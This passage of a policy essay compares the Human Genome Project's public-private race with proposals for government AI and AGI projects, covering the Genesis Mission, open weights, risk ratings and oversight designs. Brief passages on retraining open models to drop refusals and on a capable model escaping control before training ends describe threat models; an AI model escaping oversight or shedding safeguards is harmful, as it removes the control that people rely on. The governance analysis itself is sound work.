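The public centres worked from maps. A centre took a piece of DNA whose position in the genome it knew, broke it up, sequenced the fragments and reassembled it. Venter's method, whole-genome shotgun sequencing, broke up the entire genome at random, without a map, and used a computer to find where the fragments overlapped. This was faster, but it was like doing one enormous jigsaw instead of thousands of small ones, and critics expected gaps and wrongly joined fragments.

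In May 1998 Venter announced that Celera would sequence the human genome in three years for $300 million. Applied Biosystems had just built a much faster sequencing machine, and its parent company provided the money. By then the public project had spent about $1 billion and finished 4 percent of the human sequence.

Collins kept the final goal but changed nearly everything else. The project would first produce a rough draft covering 90 percent of the genome and fill the gaps afterwards. The draft was due by the end of 2001, a deadline later moved up to the spring of 2000. Five centres would do 85 percent of the work. Their directors joined a conference call every Friday and shared data with one another almost as soon as they produced it. Waterston's laboratory ran 19 hours a day. The biologist Sydney Brenner compared the new regime to "Stalinist Russia". The public centres bought the same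 sequencing machines as Celera, from Celera's own parent company, whose head, Tony White, said, "we set off an arms race and we were in the arms business." The National Research Council had warned against this kind of crash programme ten years earlier, but the machines were now ready for it.

Celera could also use everything the public centres posted, and Collins disliked racing a rival to whom he gave new data every 24 hours. Donohue and Love write in *Perspectives on the Human Genome Project and Genomics* that the extent to which Celera's draft depended on that data is still disputed. They also think the familiar story of a public hero and a private villain is too simple, because the project's archive contains many documents about attempts to cooperate.

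One attempt succeeded. Under a *Memorandum of Understanding* between Celera Genomics and the Berkeley Drosophila Genome Project, Celera agreed to sequence the fruit fly genome at its own expense, and the publicly funded Berkeley group agreed to supply maps and close gaps. Celera would put the results in the public database, as it had already promised and as the Berkeley group's federal grant required. In the summer of 1999 Celera announced that it had sequenced the fly in four months.

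The talks on the human genome failed. The two sides met in December 1999 to discuss merging their data. Celera wanted exclusive commercial distribution for up to five years, but Collins would accept only six to twelve months. Celera also wanted all internet access to go through its own site, according to *Celera, 10/99--2/00, 2000*, an archive summary by the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the part of NIH that Collins ran. In March 2000 the Wellcome Trust gave the press a confidential letter from Collins to Celera, and the company called its competitor's tactics "slimy".

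On 14 March 2000 President Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, praised scientists who released raw sequence data and encouraged others to do the same. Shares in Celera and other biotechnology companies fell sharply, which neither leader had intended. Clinton then told his science adviser to "make these guys work together". Patrinos brokered an agreement between Collins and Venter through what TIME's *The Race Is Over* (2000) called "pizza diplomacy". On 26 June they appeared together at the White House and shared the credit for two rough drafts. A plan to publish together broke down that December, and their papers came out separately in February 2001. Celera stopped there, but the public project continued and declared the sequence complete in April 2003, two years ahead of Watson's target.

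People had to agree on what counted as finishing the genome, whereas anyone could see whether Apollo had landed. The 2003 sequence still had a few hundred gaps in the regions the project had set out to cover, and researchers did not publish a complete one until 2022.

*Notes from a Revolution* argues that two competing efforts produced the first draft sooner than either would have alone. That is probably right, though Applied Biosystems thought its new machines would have ensured that the genome was finished by 2005 even without the race.

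### What Celera's restrictions cost

Between 2001 and 2003, Celera controlled the genes that only it had sequenced. Anyone could view them for free after agreeing not to redistribute the data or use it commercially. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for fuller access, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence. Everyone knew that the public project would sequence the same genes by 2003, which would end these restrictions.

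Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, studied the 1,682 Celera genes, about 6 percent of the total. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each, compared with 2.1 for genes that the public project had sequenced in 2001. Three percent of the Celera genes had a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 percent of the others.

Part of that gap arose because the public centres first targeted genes they knew to be medically important. To account for this, Williams adjusted for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001, and ran two more analyses. One followed the same genes over time and showed that research on them increased once the restrictions ended. The other compared Celera genes that became free in 2002 with those that became free in 2003. Earlier interest in the genes did not predict which group they fell into, yet scientists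 knew less about the 2003 group years later. Williams estimates that Celera's terms reduced later research and products by 20 to 30 percent. The evidence is better for research than for products, because the two extra analyses do not cover diagnostic tests.

Williams doesn't conclude that Celera did more harm than good. If its arrival made the whole genome available earlier, that gain could outweigh the loss on these genes. Williams suggests that paying Celera a lump sum to release its data might have been better than the restrictions.

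### The ELSI programme

Watson reserved 3 percent of his budget, later 5 percent, for research on the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of the project, and the Department of Energy set aside a similar share. On American spending of about $3 billion, that comes to between $90 million and $150 million. Boyer and McEwen say in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)* that Congress has required no other programme of this kind for a particular scientific project, and that this one began as "essentially a political afterthought". NHGRI reported that by the programme's sixth year it had funded research and education and held workshops that led to policy recommendations.

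The ELSI programme had no power to act on its findings, and no independent body existed to turn them into policy. The officials who ran the genome project also supervised the programme. *What's ELSI got to do with it?* (2008), by a former coordinator of the Energy Department's share of the programme, calls it an "un-commission". An official evaluation published by NHGRI in 1996 found that the programme's working group had too many responsibilities and sat too low in government for some of the policy work expected of it. Congress did not pass a general law against genetic discrimination by employers and health insurers until 2008.

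The project's spending on ethics also failed to prevent ethical problems in its own conduct. Nearly 75 percent of the 2001 draft came from the DNA of one anonymous man. Undark's *Haunting the Human Genome Project* (2024), based on more than 100 archived documents, concluded that the project's sourcing of DNA was more ethically fraught than its official publications had suggested.

### A genome project for AI

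Lilian Coral, writing in Stanford Social Innovation Review, wants the United States to lead an international AI effort modeled on the genome project, with universities, national laboratories and companies taking part. A meeting like the one in Bermuda would set rules for releasing large language models and keeping them open, and the effort would build a public model for civic institutions. Coral also wants investment in ethical, legal and social safeguards, and cites as precedent the 5 percent that the genome project set aside for them.

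Part of the case is economic. Coral writes that $3.8 billion of federal money helped to produce $796 billion of economic impact, "more than a 141 to 1 return". Those two numbers give 209 to 1. A ratio of 141 to 1 requires a cost of about $5.6 billion, which is roughly $3.8 billion adjusted to 2010 dollars. The larger problem is that the $796 billion isn't a return in the investor's sense. It comes from a study by Battelle, a research organisation, that counted the output of the genomics industry and the business it created for others, and output includes the cost of producing it. The ratio also credits the project with all of that output, although Celera and other companies were ready to sequence genes without it. A large industry did grow up around free data, but the ratio can't be used to predict what a dollar of public money would earn in AI.

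The Bermuda agreement held because two funders enforced it through their grants, which Coral leaves out. Coral says that governments agreed to it, but most of the people who voted had no authority to bind anyone. Celera took no grant for the human genome and kept its own terms. The leading AI developers are in Celera's position. A threat of exclusion worked on Germany because its scientists badly wanted to belong to the project, but OpenAI or Anthropic would lose much less by staying out.

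Setting aside 5 percent of a public AI project's budget for ethics would be worthwhile, because it would pay for work that companies have little reason to fund. But judging by the Human Genome Project's program on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI), the money would produce only studies and recommendations. A public project that trains its own models also needs someone outside its management who can delay a release.

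### Why a model is not a sequence

The human sequence was safe to publish immediately. It describes something that already exists in every human body, and a centre that posted an error could correct it the next night. The misuse people feared most was discrimination by employers and insurers, and laws can regulate both.

An open language model is usually one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set in training that determine what the model does. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's knowledge and retrain it to answer requests it used to refuse. If the model turns out to be good at breaking into computer networks or designing a pathogen, nobody can recall the copies. Olson complained that scientists needed more than 24 hours to find out whether a sequencing machine was working properly. He lost that argument over the genome, but he would be right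 about a powerful model, because the time before release is the last chance to find a danger that someone can still contain.

Open weights let outside researchers run a model themselves and study it much more thoroughly, and they free a hospital or a city from depending on one supplier. Celera's terms put people off even though they were mild and short-lived, so restrictions on models would probably put off some users too. For a model well behind the best, the benefits of release are likely to outweigh the risk, since anyone who wants to misuse such a model can already use others. But a public model that far behind is hardly a rival to the leading developers, and releasing it becomes more dangerous as it catches up with them.

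A public AI project could still apply the Bermuda rule to most of its other results, such as safety tests, accident reports, monitoring tools and failed methods. It would also have to hold back a few of these. For example, a detailed test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may itself help someone build one.

### When the private side spends more

The public genome project kept up with Celera partly because it had enough money. Lambright estimates that the two spent about the same amount between 1998 and 2001. A public AI project would compete with companies that spend many times more each year than the genome project spent in fifteen years.

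A public AI project would also lack the genome project's strongest advantage over Celera, which was that it would soon give away the sequence Celera was selling. Celera later closed its subscription service and put its data in the public database, as The Scientist's *Dueling Databases* reported, though by then it had earned hundreds of millions of dollars. A free AI model doesn't destroy the market for paid ones, because the companies will have a better model to sell next year.

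Racing is therefore a poor plan for a project with much less money, but the history of the genome project offers some cheaper options. In 1994 the drug company Merck worried that other firms would patent gene fragments and obstruct its research. Maxson Jones and colleagues describe how Merck paid Waterston's laboratory to sequence such fragments and put them in the public database within 48 hours. By August 1995 Waterston had released about 163,000 sequences. Merck needed data it could use without asking a competitor's permission. Banks and hospitals that rely on AI have a similar interest in safety tests that no developer controls, and a government could share the cost of those tests with them.

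A government could also adapt Williams's lump-sum idea by paying a developer to publish a safety method that it would otherwise keep to itself. Or, as in the fruit fly agreement, the government could offer scientific data or expert staff on condition that the developer publish the results. Both options need the developer's consent. Celera agreed to release the fly genome openly but refused to do the same with the human genome, which was worth far more to the company.

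## The Genesis Mission and proposals for a government AGI project, 2025 to 2026

A government that built AGI itself would not need a developer's consent. AI companies' spending in 2026 has made it hard to defend one argument for such a project, which is that only a state could pay for AGI, just as only a state could pay for the Moon landing.

### What Apollo's budget would buy

In July 2025 Berg and Ho, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimated how large a model the US government could train if it spent on AI what it once spent on space. They took NASA's peak share of the economy, 0.8 percent, which is about $244 billion a year today, and assumed three years of spending at that level. They measured the result in FLOP, the number of single arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The steps are:

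- A fifth of the money goes on things other than hardware, which leaves about $195 billion a year for chips.
- In the first year a dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, and each year after that it buys 1.3 times as much as the year before. Three years of purchases are therefore worth 195 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.69), or about $779 billion at first-year prices. That buys 1.7 × 10²² operations per second.
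- Chips in a training run manage only about 40 percent of their rated speed, but storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 doubles that speed. The usable total is about 1.4 × 10²² operations per second.
- Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, this comes to 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

That is about 5,700 times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Berg and Ho give the ratio as 10,000, which better fits their higher overall estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. They thought a national project could complete a training run of this size by the end of 2027. It would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but they expected chips to run short before electricity did. They did not account for how such a large buyer would affect chip prices. They also noted that developers have to do smaller trial runs first, which take time regardless of funding.

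Companies now spend on this scale without a national project. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) put Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion, Alphabet's at up to $205 billion, Microsoft's at about $170 billion and Meta's at up to $145 billion. The four plans total as much as $740 billion, slightly more than Berg and Ho's imaginary government would spend in three years.

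This comparison somewhat overstates how much the companies will spend on developing new models. Capital spending also covers warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and much of the new hardware will run existing models for customers. The four companies are also rivals, so nobody will put $740 billion into one model. Still, Amazon alone plans to spend nearly as much in 2026 as the Apollo-scale project would in a year.

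A government has legal authority that Amazon lacks. Berg and Ho estimate that merging the companies' computing resources would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power as it would otherwise have, without buying more chips. The government could also get power equipment sooner by using the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders ahead of other customers'. It can pay for work that earns nothing, such as safety research that every developer may use, though that would cost far less than $244 billion a year.

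### The Genesis Mission

The US government has started a much smaller project. On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission under the Department of Energy. Its goal, according to the department's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

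Officials compared the Genesis Mission with the Manhattan Project and Apollo. The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), describes an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Energy Secretary Chris Wright mentioned Apollo as well. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, called the mission the "largest marshaling of the federal government's scientific apparatus since the Apollo Project" (McKenzie, 2025, *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*).

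An executive order cannot create funding or legal powers. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025), in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, pointed out that the order's immediate tasks were mostly planning and coordination, that it gave specific instructions only to the Department of Energy, and that the rest would depend on Congress, other agencies and companies. Congress had already given the department $150 million, available until September 2026, for similar work on AI models.

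The mission centres on a shared computing system, the American Science and Security Platform. It is meant to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers with commercial cloud computing, federal scientific data, AI models trained for particular sciences, and robotic laboratories. An AI agent could then propose an experiment, have a robot carry it out, and use the result to choose the next one. The order gave the department 270 days to try to show the platform working on at least one problem.

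In July 2026 the department chose its first 278 projects and promised the winners access to the platform. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest, worth $60 million over three years, will use AI to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply. In October the department added 12 second-phase awards worth $159 million, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). One will pay for a detailed simulation of an experimental fusion machine, and another for the design of microchips that can survive in space. The first year's total was 297 projects. The same package included $96 million for early-career researchers,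 according to Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026).

The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) gives a much larger figure, which counts commitments from more than 15 agencies. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Kratsios told a House committee the money would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027. So at least part of the $5 billion would probably have gone to other science. Darío Gil, the mission's director, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to it, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

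Industry is contributing in kind. In October, 11 companies promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*). The total had reached $2.5 billion by late November. Credits are worth less than cash because researchers can spend them only on the donor's products. Even with industry's contributions counted at face value, the agencies and companies together have committed about three percent of what one year of spending would be at Apollo's peak share of the economy.

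According to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking* (Wilkinson, 2026), both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would cap Genesis-related work at about $467.8 million across three department offices. A House Appropriations Committee summary lists $125 million more for the department's whole Office of Science than in 2026, with increases for computing and AI that include Genesis. Appropriators had backed the mission in June but asked for more detail on its costs and infrastructure, according to AGU (2026), a society of Earth and space scientists. Gil told Wilkinson that the mission would take a decade and could not succeed at the intended scale "without Congress making it their own".

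None of these amounts was final in early December. A stopgap law funded the department at 2026 levels until midnight on 11 December. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, thought another stopgap was the most likely outcome. On 7 December there was still no deal. According to Rosenberg (2026), in *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*, the Senate was preparing one large package to fund the government into early 2027, while House Republican leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill.

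Gil also has a less persuasive goal to offer Congress than NASA had, because nobody will be able to watch research productivity double. Officials have not described the goal consistently. The Department of Energy wants to double productivity, but the White House wrote in July of doubling research "output", which would also rise if the government paid for more research. Counting papers won't show whether productivity has doubled, since AI makes papers easy to write. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, worries that machine-generated results could overwhelm peer review. Jeannot also objects that national security and industrial competition set the mission's priorities more than scientists' own judgment does.

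### Why Genesis is not an AGI project

The order defines the mission as a national effort to apply AI to scientific discovery. The White House's July announcement describes 18 challenges, including the causes of chronic disease, childhood cancer, the electricity grid and the manufacture of nuclear weapon parts. None of them is about building a general AI system or about alignment. The mission trains models for particular sciences but relies heavily on companies for general-purpose AI.

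In October, the Department of Energy confusingly called its tools "Super Intelligence", a term writers on AI normally use for systems far better than people at almost everything. The department used it for tools including software that will run particle accelerators. The law behind the $150 million is a better reason to suspect a larger ambition, because Sokhansanj and Arnold say it directs the department to create "self-improving" models. But the uses they mention, chip design and new energy technologies, fall far short of a plan for AGI.

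The order's safety rules are almost entirely about security. The platform has to meet federal standards for classified information, cybersecurity and supply chains. The department has to vet everyone who wants access, and outside partners must follow privacy and export-control law. These rules should help keep out spies and thieves, but they do much less to stop an approved researcher's AI agent from designing something dangerous. The order also requires a yearly report to the president on the platform, its users, its discoveries and its commercial partnerships, but the report doesn't have to cover accidents or misuse.

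Sokhansanj and Arnold see the same gap in biology, where the mission could combine large biological datasets, powerful models and automated laboratories. A May 2025 order required the White House science office to replace the federal policy on research that could make pathogens more dangerous, and to revise or replace the rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA. The office had not finished either task when Genesis began.

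### Should a government build AGI?

Security is the best reason to want a government AGI project. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model without paying to train it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report which found that companies may be unable to protect their weights from determined states without government help. That is a good argument for government help with security, but a government could guard a company's data centre without taking over its research.

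A single project would also stop American developers from racing one another. A company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a rival that doesn't, and a project with no domestic rival could afford to wait. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, count this central control over safeguards as one of two advantages of a national project. The other is that fewer people would get hold of dangerous capabilities. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction by default, and they nonetheless oppose the idea. They rated the main risks of several possible futures, three of which are shown here:

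| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies lead, with light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |

On these ratings, a national project makes terrorists or criminals less likely to misuse AI, but it makes war and tyranny more likely, and the risk of losing control of the AI remains high. The project would concentrate power because whoever directed it would control the most capable AI in the country, and no other developer could match it.

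Barnett and Scher list seven things that would have to go right. The United States would have to keep its lead, keep the technology from terrorists, avoid war, overcome any limits in hardware or software, avoid building a misaligned system, turn its lead into a decisive advantage over other countries, and prevent a seizure of power at home. If each independently had an 80 percent chance, the chance of all seven would be about 21 percent. They aren't independent, since a long lead would make it easier to be careful about alignment. But some of them conflict, because China would have more reason to attack as the United States got closer to a decisive advantage.

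The physicist Max Tegmark objected to the Commission's 2024 proposal on similar grounds. He called a race to AGI a suicide race, because nobody knows how to control what the winner would build.

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high partly because they define the project as an attempt to race ahead and gain unilateral control over AI worldwide. A government could in principle merge its developers for security and slow down while negotiating with China. But it would have to convince China of that intent, and a merger that multiplied the largest project's computing power would look much like the start of a race. Barnett and Scher prefer an international "off switch", the technical and legal means to halt AI development everywhere, though they admit that it would be difficult to set up. They call the present arrangement, in which companies develop AGI, extremely unsafe too.

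### Safety features for a central project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no side on whether to centralise, but asks how to limit the damage if a government does. Many of the proposals aim to get bad news to people who can act on it, which NASA failed to do with the Phillips report. Technical teams would report on their models at regular intervals (such as every quarter), whenever the computing power behind a model grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. In 2025, companies already had rules tied to growth in computing power. OpenAI retested its models at every doubling, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase.

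Urgent warnings would go through a channel modelled on CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could file a formal dissent, which the project would have to resolve. They could stay anonymous by having someone else argue their case.

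The project would also need people with the power to stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts, authorized by Congress to approve or forbid training a new model or giving an existing one wider permissions. This board would have far more power than Apollo's first safety panel had. Either leaders or technical staff could call an emergency pause. At fixed checkpoints, developers would have to make a positive case that continuing was safe, and an internal audit body and a separate risk team would check their work.

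The project would also have a geopolitical division to follow foreign projects and plan for crises such as the theft of a model or a threat of attack. Another team would develop ways to verify an international agreement, perhaps through controls built into chips. The board would also limit how much research AI systems could do by themselves, and the project would plan in advance how to use them for safety work as well as for making models more capable.

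Most of this is sensible, but two parts look weak. The reports and pauses depend on tests that can detect a dangerous ability or a hidden aim, and Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that the science of testing models is young. A board would also find its veto hardest to use when it mattered most, if the president was convinced that China was months behind. Few of the internal safeguards need a government project, however. Congress could require private developers to have dissent channels, independent auditors and checkpoints, and could do so without putting the most capable AI under one person's command.

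### The government as gatekeeper

In 2026 the US government moved towards controlling the companies' models instead of building its own. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which Lawfare published in October 2026, describes how this happened and calls the result a licensing system in practice. An executive order in June disclaimed any licensing requirement and called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may send abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

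The administration's AI testing framework gave officials a kind of leverage over AI developers that the Genesis Mission's grants do not, and it cost very little. It is also much less open than Apollo's flights or the genome project's data. In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration would not disclose how the framework worked, so outsiders can't tell whether officials are applying a consistent safety standard or bargaining with each company.

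Checks before release also come late, because an official who first sees a model 30 days before its release cannot prevent harm in the months before that. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a thief could steal a model's weights, or its developers could misuse it, while it was still used only inside the company, and that a sufficiently capable model could escape control before its training was complete.
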